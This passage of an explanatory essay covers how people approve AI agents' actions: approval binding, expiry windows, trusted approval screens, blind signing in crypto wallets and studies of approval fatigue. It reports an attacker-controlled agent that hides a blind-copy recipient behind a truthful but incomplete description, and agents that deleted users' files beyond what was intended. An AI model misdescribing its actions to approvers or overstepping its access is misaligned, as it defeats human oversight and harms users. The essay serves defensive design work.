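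| New information might change the choice | The shop has learned that the kettles can be repaired |

Binding already catches the changed account. The others need revalidation, an expiry window or another question to the manager.

Refusals can go out of date too, and the same guidance suggests regularly reviewing decisions to take no action. A manager who refused a refund because the customer hadn't sent a photo of the broken kettle may well approve it once the photo arrives, so software shouldn't keep applying her refusal indefinitely.

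### Withdrawing an approval

Under both the American rule and the English guide, patients can withdraw consent at any time, including during the procedure. The guide recommends that the practitioner stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong, and explain what would happen if the procedure were left unfinished. If stopping would put the patient's life at risk, the practitioner may be entitled to continue until the danger has passed.

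Approval software needs the same distinction. If the manager presses cancel after seven of her 12 refunds have gone out, the software can stop there, because the refunds don't depend on each other. It shouldn't stop halfway through moving a customer's balance to a new account. If she cancels then, the screen should let her choose between finishing the transfer and restoring the old balance.

A cancellation can also arrive at almost the same moment as the payment, so the software should check for one in the same indivisible step that uses up the approval. Otherwise the manager may see a message confirming a cancellation that had no effect.

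### Limits other than time

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons (DoD, 2023), sets time limits for a much graver kind of action. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

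The limit on area is relatively new. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the original directive mentioned only time, while the 2023 version also allows other constraints. He adds that the Pentagon softened the requirement from a duty to "ensure" these results to a duty to provide "sufficient confidence". The directive may change again. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described an update as pending in July 2026.

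Adding an area makes sense because things can go wrong well before a deadline. A weapon that strays over a village after two minutes is still inside a ten-minute window. The equivalent for refunds is a cap on the number of orders or the total, which would have stopped the shop's software at the thirteenth customer however recent the approval was. (Such caps matter even more for standing permissions.)

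Unlike the hospital form, the directive concerns the completion of an action. It also allows the operator to keep an engagement going by giving more input, so the task can continue after the window ends. A long-running agent could likewise pause at its deadline and ask whether to continue.

### A simple model of drift

A small calculation helps to compare windows. Suppose that changes relevant to a refund arrive at random, once every 10 hours on average, and that they are equally likely at any time of day. Divide a wait of *t* hours into *n* short, equal slices. The chance of a change in one slice is about *t*/(10*n*), so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is about (1 − *t*/(10*n*))ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*t*/10). The chance of at least one change is therefore:

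1 − exp(−*t*/10)

The chance of a relevant change is about 0.8% after 5 minutes and 55% after 8 hours. In the shop, the chance was 32% during the 3 hours and 55 minutes before the manager's decision and 0.8% during the 5 minutes after it. A strict time limit on the approval would have removed almost none of the risk, because the facts were already old when the manager approved.

The shop can also choose the risk it will accept and calculate the window from that. It would have to act within about six minutes to keep the chance of a change at 1%, or within about 31 minutes to keep it at 5%.

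The drawback of shorter windows is that more requests expire before anyone answers. Suppose the manager takes an hour to answer on average, with the delay random in the same way as the changes. Suppose also that whenever a request expires, the software immediately sends a new one with current facts.

| Request stays open for | Chance of a change if she answers at the last moment | Average chance of a change before she answers | Requests sent per answer |
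|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 0.4% | 12.5 |
| 30 minutes | 4.9% | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 4.1% | 1.6 |
| 8 hours | 55% | 9.1% | 1.0 |

The average risk with an 8-hour window is only 9.1%, despite the alarming figure in the second column, because she rarely takes that long to answer. A 5-minute window reduces the average risk to 0.4% but requires 12.5 requests for every answer. On these numbers, a one-hour window seems a fair compromise, since it more than halves the average risk and adds only a few requests.

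Real absences are less convenient than those in the model. The manager was away from 10:00 to 13:55, so with a 5-minute window, 47 requests would have expired before she got back. She would then have had five minutes to answer the next one. People may well stop reading requests carefully when they face a stream of them or a countdown.

Revalidation greatly reduces the risk of acting on an outdated approval. Suppose a check just before payment catches nine out of ten relevant changes. The changes it misses then occur once every 100 hours on average instead of once every 10, and the chance of at least one during an 8-hour wait falls from 55% to 7.7%. The window can therefore be ten times longer for the same risk, without anyone having to review more. The check doesn't help if the manager has changed her mind, which is one reason to keep an expiry window as well.

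The model's weakest assumption is that the rate is steady. Complaints about kettles probably come in bursts after a bad batch ships, and few facts about them change overnight. The shop could estimate the rate from its own logs, separately for refunds, supplier payments and price changes. It would also have to consider how much an error would cost, since a 0.8% chance of wrongly refunding 40 euros is tolerable but the same chance of wrongly sending out a sum like Citibank's isn't.

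### What current software allows

Actual settings range from minutes to years. Ping Identity sells sign-in software that uses CIBA, and its developer documentation, *PingOne Platform APIs*, gives a default request lifetime of 120 seconds and a maximum of 300. Under the CIBA standard, the business may ask for a particular lifetime, but the provider decides. Fernandez and colleagues encourage providers to consider this preference where doing so improves the customer's experience, for example by ending a request when the business no longer needs the answer.

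That division of control is sensible for agents too. An agent may know that a ticket offer ends in four minutes, which is useful to the approver. But an agent that could set any deadline could also rush people with a very short one, or keep an old request open for weeks until somebody approved it.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, describes much longer waits. The typical wait is "months or years" when an application pauses a whole task for approval, compared with minutes when an outside tool pauses to ask the user something. The platform stores the paused task, so the agent doesn't have to keep running.

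Cloudflare's sample program for approving expenses waits up to seven days for approval, which is 5,040 times as long as CIBA's 120 seconds. Under the drift model, a relevant change is practically certain if the approver takes all seven days. The comparison is a little unfair, because a CIBA customer is often standing at a till, while a manager may review expenses once a week. An expense claim for last month's train ticket also changes much less than a list of faulty orders.

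If nobody answers within seven days, the sample reports an error, mentions escalation to a manager, and stops without paying. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. In both samples, an unanswered request correctly goes to a person or results in no action.

The expense program's order of steps is less reassuring, because it checks the expense before waiting for approval and then relies on that earlier result when it processes the expense. In the sample, the check only confirms that the amount is above zero, which stays true as long as the stored amount doesn't change. But if a developer used the same order for invoice 4711, with the blocklist check before the approval, the program could pay a vendor that had been blocked six days earlier. Repeating the check after the approval would prevent this.

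The program also sets no time limit on approvals. It doesn't need one as long as processing starts the moment the manager answers. But if a developer later adds a queue, so that approved expenses wait for the monthly payment run, the program could pay expenses that were approved weeks earlier.

### Designing for late approvals

Giving an approver a long time to answer a request is much safer if she decides based on current facts. The software can keep one request open all day and update it when she opens it, without sending 47 notifications.

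Suppose that by 13:55 all 19 new orders had already received their flags. A good screen would handle the manager's return in four steps.

1. **Show the age.** The top of the page gives the time of the request, 10:00, and how long it has waited. This is easy to add. In Cloudflare's sample, the list of pending approvals already stores the time of each request.
2. **Refresh the facts on opening.** The software runs the search again before it enables the approval button. If it can't reach the order database, the page should display the time of the last successful check and leave the button disabled.
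3. **Highlight what changed.** The page shows "12 orders, 480 euros at 10:00" next to "31 orders, 1,310 euros now", with the 19 additions listed separately. A manager who sees only the new total has to remember the old one, and if she never opened the request that morning, she has nothing to compare it with.
4. **Ask for a decision on the new content.** She can refund the original 12, refund all 31, or refuse. Whichever refunds she chooses become a new action request, with their own digest and deadline.

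Only material differences need highlighting. If the page also marked every corrected phone number, the 19 additions would be harder to spot.

If the facts change again while she is reading, the page should keep the old list visible, disable the button, and tell her that there is an update. If the page replaces the list without warning, she may click a button that now applies to a different list, much as the browser agent clicked an advertisement that had just loaded.

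An approval she has already given may need similar treatment if too much time passes before the software acts on it, though she doesn't have to start over. Medical Protection's *When should consent be taken?*, advice for doctors, recommends using the confirmation before a procedure to check whether anything material has changed and whether the patient has more questions. The doctor then documents the confirmation, for instance by adding a signed and dated note to the original form. The refund software could show the manager her earlier decision and any changes since, prompt her to say whether it still stands, and store her answer with its own timestamp.

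An escalated request needs the full screen, because the new approver has no earlier decision to confirm. If the request goes to the manager's boss after 24 hours without a decision, the boss should see the orders, the amounts and the reasons. Tsipursky recommends giving every approver a visible way to ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. For an old request, the question will often be whether anyone still needs the action.

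## What should the approval screen show?

Binding, time limits and revalidation hold the software to what the approver accepted, but they don't help if the screen misled her. The shop's manager could sign a request for 31 refunds while her phone displayed 12. Her signature would be genuine, the digests would match, and the gateway would pay 31 customers.

### What you see is what you sign

In the 1990s, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen worked on legally binding digital signatures for European projects. They coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that signed data must mean what the signer saw on the screen.

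A signature can't by itself guarantee that everyone sees the same content, because software computes it from the file's data, not from what the screen shows. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (2012) gives the example of a price quotation that updates itself with the latest exchange rates. The file doesn't change, so the signature stays valid, but a customer who opens it a week later may see different prices from those the seller saw when signing. Attackers can misuse the same feature.

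People may also think a valid signature proves more than it does. *Digital Dotted Lines* (2024), a study of a prototype for signing documents, found that users trusted signatures even when the signer had attached irrelevant personal data. They tended to take tick marks and the word "valid" to mean "trustworthy". A green tick beside "signature valid" on an approval screen could therefore reassure a manager about a payee, although the software has checked only that nobody altered the request.

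### Two screens for the same email

An agent often writes the description that the approver reads. This is convenient because the agent can explain the proposed action and the reason for it in ordinary language. But the description is least reliable when the agent has misunderstood its task or an attacker has taken control of it, which is also when the approver most needs an accurate description.

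The alternative is trusted rendering, in which code that the agent can't alter builds the screen from the request itself. Kodathala and colleagues use an email example to compare the two approaches. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, prepares the email but blind-copies an outside address.

| | Screen written by the agent | Screen built from the request |
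|---|---|---|
| Heading | Approval request | Send to boss@example.test and collector@example.test |
| Warning | None | Two recipients, with both addresses |
| Recipients | boss@example.test | The boss, and a blind copy to the collector address |
| Subject | Weekly report | Weekly report |
| Content | Mentions the file report.txt | The text of the message |
| Agent's explanation | Makes up the whole description | In a box at the bottom, marked as untrusted |

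Every statement in the agent's description is true. The boss will get the email, with that subject. An approver who compares the description with the user's instructions will see that they match, because the only problem is something the agent left out.

Trusted rendering can show only what the request contains, so it would miss the extra files that a hook adds to a commit.

Kodathala and colleagues audited agent runtimes and judged that only OpenClaw came with trusted rendering, meaning an approval screen that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of text. The other runtimes that handle structured requests leave application developers to build the screen themselves.

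### Rules for the screen

ASU follows six rules for its screens, based mostly on the ways Kodathala and colleagues found that a screen could mislead people. The list below combines these rules with another about consequences.

1. **List every recipient and target.** For an email this includes copies and blind copies, and for other actions it includes accounts, web addresses and files. A second recipient is easy to miss in a minor field, so ASU puts all of them in the heading. It also checks whether each one is new.

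2. **Show values as the software will use them.** An amount needs its currency, and a file needs its full location. If the software will fill in a default, the screen should show that value too. At Citibank, this would have meant showing that the loan principal was about to leave the bank.

3. **Make hidden characters visible.** Some characters take up space but display nothing, so part of a value can end up off the screen. ASU replaces such characters with a visible marker and warns the approver. It shortens long values, with a button to see the rest.

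4. **Make different requests look different.** Otherwise, the approver can't know which one she is accepting, as with the two payments that produced identical prompts in the MCP test. Kodathala and colleagues found a milder case in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. The protocol identifies each merchant by a code and rejected all their attempts to redirect payments. But its sample screen shows a name that the merchant chooses, and two merchants can choose the same name.

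5. **Keep the agent's words separate and mark them as unverified.** This applies to its explanation and to any field names it chose, since a name that resembles one of the system's own labels could look like an official confirmation. ASU keeps the explanation closed until the approver opens it.

6. **State the consequences and whether anyone can undo them.** "Close account 4471" doesn't tell the approver whether the customer's records will disappear. People may also assume that they can reverse an action when they can't. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, cite earlier research that found this among users of cryptocurrency wallets. ASU goes part of the way by flagging commands that contain further code to run.

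Stating the consequences takes more work than following the other rules. The request contains the account number, but somebody who knows the system has to write down what closing an account does and how long afterward the shop can restore it.

### Testing the screens on language models

Some agent products already use a language model instead of a person to approve actions, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine companies as approvers. Each model received the user's original instructions and one approval request, and had to refuse any action that the user hadn't asked for or that could cause harm.

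The researchers wrote 34 requests. In 23 of them the action had been altered, for example by adding a recipient or changing an account number. The other 11 were harmless but looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment that the user had requested. Every model judged each request four times on each of three screens, for a total of 6,120 decisions. One screen showed only the agent's description, one was built from the request and included the agent's explanation in a marked box, and one was the same as the second but without the explanation.

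| | Agent's description | Screen built from the request, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Altered requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |
| Range across the 15 models | 0% | 0% to 39% |

All 15 models approved the email with the blind copy when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the screen built from the request. One model justified its approval by saying that the action matched the user's request "exactly", but it objected to the blind copy on the other screen.

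How much the full screen helped depended on what the agent's description left out. The models never caught an extra recipient, a false description or hidden text from the agent's words alone, and always caught them on the full screen. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses even from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address. The full screen worked least well when a wrong value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and the models refused 88% of these requests. Software could help in such cases by comparing the account with those the user has paid before.

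Some of the descriptions were the same for an altered request as for a harmless one, so no approver could have told the two requests apart. The paired actions in EffectMatch's tests had the same problem.

Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had put placeholder text in many of the messages to avoid using real content. The full screen displayed this text, and in 88 of the 103 refusals, the model's stated reason was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those 88, the refusal rate falls from 16% to about 2%, and all the remaining refusals concern one payment with a confusing memo.

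The placeholder can't explain the main result, because the models would still have caught 92% of altered requests even if every correct refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss. But it does illustrate how a screen that shows more gives an approver more to object to. She may refuse a good email if its text appears as formatting code.

Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, and they warn that their results don't show how often people would notice these changes. A model processes the whole screen each time, while a manager may glance at the heading and press the button.

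It is also unclear whether people should see the agent's explanation at all. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. One of the simulated approvers, which are simple programs that follow fixed rules, treated the explanation as true whenever it was on the screen. That program let through 54% of attacks with a false description, even when the rest of the screen was accurate, but only 5% when the explanation was removed. People probably fall somewhere between the models and this program. Keeping the explanation closed by default seems sensible, since approvers who want to know the agent's reasons can still open it.

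### Blind signing and the Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency users have faced this problem for years. They keep the private keys to their money in a wallet, an app or small device, and approve each transaction by signing it. Transactions often send instructions to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The wallet may receive these instructions as a function code and a row of long numbers. Signing data that the user can't understand is called blind signing.

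According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025. Al-Monitor's *North Korea behind $1.5 billion crypto theft, FBI says* (2025) described it as the largest crypto theft in history. Bybit said attackers had exploited security protocols during a transaction and sent the money to an unknown address.

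*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), an announcement on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, lists Bybit among the losses that blind signing contributed to. Bruikman argues that even when an attack begins elsewhere, the last step is typically a confirmation that the user can't meaningfully understand. The Foundation was announcing a remedy for blind signing, so it had some interest in emphasising this cause. The FBI's notice doesn't cover what Bybit's staff saw on their screens.

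### What wallet users did with a clearer screen

Before testing clearer screens on people, Qin and Duan surveyed 50 wallet users, most of them experienced. When signing, 78% checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient, but few looked at details such as the expiry time. When deciding what to trust, 64% relied mainly on a familiar wallet or brand, and 32% on data they could verify.

The main experiment had 128 participants, all of whom had used such wallets before. Half saw a copy of the signing screen from MetaMask, a popular wallet. The other half saw the same screen with a panel that added a plain sentence about what would happen, the important details, and a green, yellow or red risk label. Everyone decided whether to sign six simulated requests, with no real money involved.

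| Request | Risk | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the explanatory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give a program unlimited access to a token | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

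With the panel, participants signed more of the low-risk requests and fewer of the high-risk ones, so it didn't just make them more reluctant to sign. Overall accuracy was 84.2% with the panel and 67.9% without it. They also reported much less mental effort with the panel, though some found the screen crowded. The panel may have made them too cautious about swapping tokens, which only half of them agreed to.

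The exact figures may not be reliable. The percentages don't fit two groups of 64, since no whole number of people out of 64 makes 36.5%. Nearly all of them fit groups of 52 and 51, which matches the total of 103 people in one of the statistical tests. The overall accuracy figures also don't follow from the table, with or without the medium-risk requests. However, the panel does better under every obvious way of counting.

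Participants mentioned the panel's risk labels more than any other feature. Someone who saw a red label could answer correctly without understanding the request, so the experiment can't show how much the plain sentence helped. This matters because software can't always recognise a harmful action. A payment to the wrong supplier may look ordinary, and the manager then has to notice the error herself.

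### Turning contract data into a readable request

A wallet needs information from outside the transaction to write a plain sentence. In Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, a draft standard for Ethereum, this information comes from a descriptor, a file that explains what a contract's functions and values mean. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example of someone sending 1 USDT, a digital token tied to the dollar. The wallet would produce the screen in four steps:

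1. It receives a function code, an address and the number 1000000.
2. It finds a descriptor and checks that it applies to this contract on this blockchain.
3. The descriptor labels the function "Send" and identifies the number as a token amount. USDT has six decimal places, so the wallet displays "1 USDT".
4. The wallet replaces the address with a name from a source it trusts, here "vitalik.eth".

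The transaction itself doesn't change. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, introduced this approach in 2023, and its documentation describes it as an added display layer. The public registry of descriptors later moved from Ledger to the Ethereum organisation.

Castillo and colleagues expect developers to write the descriptors for their own apps, since they know best what their functions do. But a dishonest developer could write one that makes a harmful transaction look harmless. The new system therefore lets anyone submit a descriptor, has independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and lets each wallet choose which reviewers to trust. A companion standard, ERC-8176, covers the reviews, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*.

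In *EIP-7730*, a forum discussion of the standard, the developers were still debating how to withdraw a bad descriptor. One proposal was to let reviewers revoke their approval, after which wallets would stop using the descriptor. Another participant wanted a separate status for descriptors removed as malicious. This seems worth having, because a user should get a much stronger warning about a known fraud than about a new app that nobody has reviewed yet.

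Readable names create a similar risk. If a wallet gets a name from a compromised source, the user may see a friend's name above a stranger's address. Castillo and colleagues advise wallets to show the full address alongside the name. If the wallet can't identify a token, it must warn the user instead of presenting a guess as verified.

### Completeness and readability

A screen can follow all these rules and still be too long to read. The screen ASU built for the blind-copy email also includes a session identifier and a digest, which mean nothing to most people. Both belong in the log, or behind a button for specialists.

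Leaving important fields off the approval screen can let more attacks through. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the amount and payee, as a bank might for a transfer, while the gateway still bound the approval to every other field. A simulated approver, which read the prominent fields and sometimes missed a difference, let through 20% of attacks with this screen and 6% with the full one. This was mainly because many of the attacks involved emails, and the shorter screen didn't show the subject, the text or any extra recipients. The researchers assumed how often the approver would miss a difference, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

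ERC-7730 offers both a short sentence and a full list of fields. In *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial for developers, the sentence is "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". It is much easier to read than the separate fields, but it leaves out the exchange that will handle the swap. Castillo and colleagues recommend showing the fields alongside the sentence or making them easy to open. Hardware wallets with small screens can show only the fields.

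Long lists are harder to display. One of the standard's examples is a payment to many people, and its screen names the first recipient and says how many there are in total. The example is meant to demonstrate the file format, but a wallet that displayed a real payment this way would hide nearly all the recipients.

A word sometimes shows what the user is permitting more clearly than the exact value. A user can give a program permission to spend tokens up to a certain amount, and the largest amount the field can hold has 78 digits. Under the standard, a descriptor can set a threshold above which the wallet displays "Unlimited" instead. The wallet can still make the exact number available with one tap.

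The shop could combine these ideas in its refund screen. Suppose that ten of the 12 refunds are for 35 euros, one is for 30 and one is for 100. The manager might see this:

```
Refund 12 orders, 480 euros in total

Check these first
  Order 2231   100 euros   Largest refund
  Order 2240    30 euros   Account never used before

Other orders
  10 refunds of 35 euros each      (show all)

If you approve, the shop pays each of these 12 orders once and pays no others. You can cancel until the money leaves. After that, the shop can't take it back.

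Agent's explanation, not checked   (open)
```

The screen shows the new account at the top because it might change her answer, and keeps the ten similar refunds behind a button because their order numbers are unlikely to. The same standard of materiality decides whether a difference undermines her consent. The shop's own code has to choose what goes at the top, because an agent that could arrange the page could hide the one refund she ought to question.

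With 12 orders, the shop should probably list them all. With 3,000 payments, it would have to group them, and a group total can hide a single payment to the wrong account. The shop could then split the job into several requests and put the unusual payments in a small one that the manager can read line by line.

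## Do people notice when the content is wrong?

A clear, accurate screen helps only if the approver reads it and spots what is wrong. Much of the evidence on whether people do comes from online banking, where researchers have altered payment details and counted how many customers confirmed the payment anyway.

### Altered payments

Many banks have asked customers to check payments on a phone. The customer enters the payment on a computer, and the bank texts her the amount, the account number and a code. If the details match the payment she intended, she types the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on the computer has changed the payee, the text shows the changed account number, so she can still stop the payment.

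*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied whether people notice when payment details have been altered. Three of the four researchers restated the results in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), reporting that about 21% of participants failed to notice when half the digits of the payee's account number had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through.

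Some people may not have looked at the number at all, while others may have checked only part of it. If everyone had checked four of the eight digits, they would have missed a single changed digit half the time. They would have missed four changed digits only when those were exactly the four they hadn't checked, which is one of 70 possible arrangements, or 1.4%. In the experiment, people missed the four-digit change 21% of the time. But if one person in five didn't look at the number and the others checked half of it, the expected miss rates are 21% for four changed digits and 60% for one, which is close to what the experiment found.

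Many other explanations would fit these two numbers equally well, so this doesn't establish what the participants did. It does show why one remedy may not be enough, since a better layout of the digits could help people who read half of them but not people who don't look at them.

In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (2019), Haupert and Gabert asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same confirmation method they used with their own bank. The researchers secretly replaced the account number in the second payment. Most of the customers didn't verify their payments at all.

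Many participants also checked the account number on their second device against the confirmation page instead of the invoice. Both the page and the device showed the replacement number, so they matched, and only the invoice had the right one. Participants with a technical background, or experience of several confirmation methods, were less likely to be deceived.

The shop's manager could make the same mistake. If she compares the refund on her phone with the refund on the agent's page, they may match only because both came from the same request. To catch a wrong account, she needs to check it against the customer's own record.

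### Watching a form and comparing codes

The results were better in *IntegriScreen* (2020), a small study by Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues. Their system uses a phone's camera to monitor a computer screen while someone fills in a form, and warns them about unexpected changes. Fifteen people aged 21 to 31 each entered ten bank transfers. The researchers altered three characters at a time without telling participants beforehand, and participants corrected 51 of the 56 changes (91%) before submitting.

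The phone warned participants about two of the four kinds of change, so that result doesn't measure unaided attention. They corrected 25 of 26 changes with a warning and 26 of 30 without one. Participants had the most trouble catching changes to the account number they were typing at that moment, which 12 of the 15 corrected. With so few people, the true rate for that kind of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The participants were also watching their own words appear on a form they were still editing, while an approver usually sees a finished request that someone else has prepared.

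Comparing two finished pieces of text is closer to what an approver does. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal let two people compare a security code to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. In *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017) gave this task to 25 young, educated and technically aware people in a laboratory. The participants knew what the check was for and had no other task to distract them.

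Participants accepted about 13% of wrong image codes and 40% of wrong number codes when the other person's code arrived through a different app on the same phone. The rate for number codes rose to about 60% when only one digit differed. With most methods, participants also rejected about 20% of matching codes. Errors were negligible when the two people were together and could compare their phones.

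Shirvanian and colleagues deliberately made the conditions favourable because they expected people to do badly, and poor results from alert volunteers are stronger evidence of a problem than poor results from distracted ones. Favourable conditions make the good IntegriScreen result less reassuring, because the performance of young volunteers in a short session doesn't show how well people check payments at the end of a working day.

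### Why some errors are easier to see

The size of the change clearly matters, but so does how people make the comparison. Someone who switches between two apps has to remember part of a code, which isn't necessary when both codes are in view. This supports showing the manager the old and new totals side by side.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, suggest that people missed altered payments partly because they tend to see what they expect to see. An approver may well stop at a request to delete a whole drive because it is unexpected, but almost nothing looks unusual about a payment to the right supplier, for the right amount, with two digits of the account number swapped. Even the language models that acted as approvers had the most trouble with errors of this kind.

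Bank customers also have an advantage over many people who approve agents' actions, because they know whom they meant to pay. The shop's manager may never have seen the 12 orders before the agent showed them to her, so she may have no expectation that would help her notice if it picked the wrong ones.

### What an approval rate can show

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses approval fatigue and cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do may be harmless, and a careful person would approve it.

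Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. One approver reads everything, while the other clicks at random and refuses 7% of requests.

| | Reads every request | Clicks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | Fewer than 1 of 10, on average |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 of 990 | About 69 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The first approver stops every harmful action and the second stops almost none, yet their approval rates are identical. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful. A company could test its approvers by adding requests that it knows are wrong and that can't run even if approved. Each test would add a prompt, so the company would have to use them sparingly.

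The ambiguity matters more if software learns from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. An agent that treated them as a lasting preference could automate decisions the user made without paying attention.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107:

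- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 31.8% check which file a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title.
- 20.6% approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

These are people's own accounts, and they don't fully agree. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Perhaps some of them count a glance at the file name as close attention. People may also be wrong about their own habits. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between how reviewers said they would check code and how they actually checked it.

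The sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions, because participants volunteered, many through professional contacts and online forums. The survey is better evidence that all these habits exist than of exactly how common they are.

How carefully people check also depends on the request. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. One interviewee had approved an action and then seen the agent do something different from what they expected. Careful reading might not have prevented that, since the request may have been vague.

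Many practitioners put less effort into reviewing individual requests and more into watching the agent work. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. About half set limits beforehand. Some interviewees said they watch less closely once an agent has performed reliably several times, and 31.8% of respondents said the same. The survey didn't compare beginners with experienced users, so it can't show how much of this comes with practice.

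A user who approves quickly may still be supervising the agent. Following its work and stepping in when it goes wrong may prevent more harm than reading each command. But monitoring works only while there is still time to stop or undo the action. If the shop can't reverse a refund, a manager who notices the wrong payee a minute after the money has left is too late to prevent the loss.

In the survey, 40.2% of respondents said they let agents run with little active supervision, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip or shorten their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, three hours from a deadline, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

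### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing their access to files. In 158, the agent did actual harm, such as erasing someone's home directory. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without being asked, for example by switching on "YOLO mode", a setting that allows everything. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. (Six reports fall into both groups.)

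Neither group of users overlooked an error in a clear request. In the 80 reports, there was often no request to read. One user switched off deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In the 31 reports, more attention might not have helped, because someone who approves running a script called "setup.py" can't tell from the name what it will do.

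The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many people use it without trouble. People who lose files are also much more likely to post about it than people whose agents worked without trouble, and damage that nobody noticed is mostly missing. In the reports that indicated when the user noticed the problem, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed.

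Better approvals wouldn't have prevented all of this damage. The model's mistakes contributed to the damage in 168 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed in 218, which means many of the reports involved more than one cause.

### Habituation and fatigue

Habituation is a weakening response to something that is repeated. Even a well-rested person pays less attention to the hundredth prompt than to the first, because she has learned from the earlier ones what to expect. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked similar and after a while "I stopped caring".

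Approval fatigue comes from the effort of making one decision after another. One interviewee, who reads what the agent asks for, called it exhausting. Another objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of a tool meant to save time.

Habituation and fatigue often occur together, but either can occur alone. A manager who gets one nearly identical refund request every morning for a year may be habituated but not tired. If she gets 80 very different requests in an afternoon, she may only be tired. Making prompts look different could help with habituation, but a tired manager needs fewer prompts.

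Some inattention is also sensible, because careful reading takes time. Suppose reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The approver then spends more than five and a half hours reading for each harmful action she can stop. That is worthwhile if the action would have emptied the company's bank account, but not if it would have created a stray file.

### Asking less often

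An obvious way to reduce fatigue is to interrupt people less. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files so that the agent can run commands without approval for each one. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The user must still approve access to sensitive files before the agent reads them, because a password leak can't be undone.

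On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it, and users had fewer interruptions. YoloFS also shows agents what their commands did. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user had to catch them in the final review. A person might find those changes just as plausible, especially in a long list.

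A single review at the end can also come too late to save much work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error can spoil everything that follows. A final review works only when the software can hold back the changes until then.

Filtering out harmless requests can also reduce the load. If software removed 900 harmless requests from the 1,000 in the earlier example, 10 of the remaining 100 would be harmful, so each request the approver read would be ten times as likely to be harmful. But a filter that makes mistakes can remove harmful requests that the approver should see. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports involving filters that judged a command by its text and not by its effect. Users also may not want every decision made in advance. In another experiment, participants who could set standing rules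 mostly chose to have the agent ask.

### Making people look

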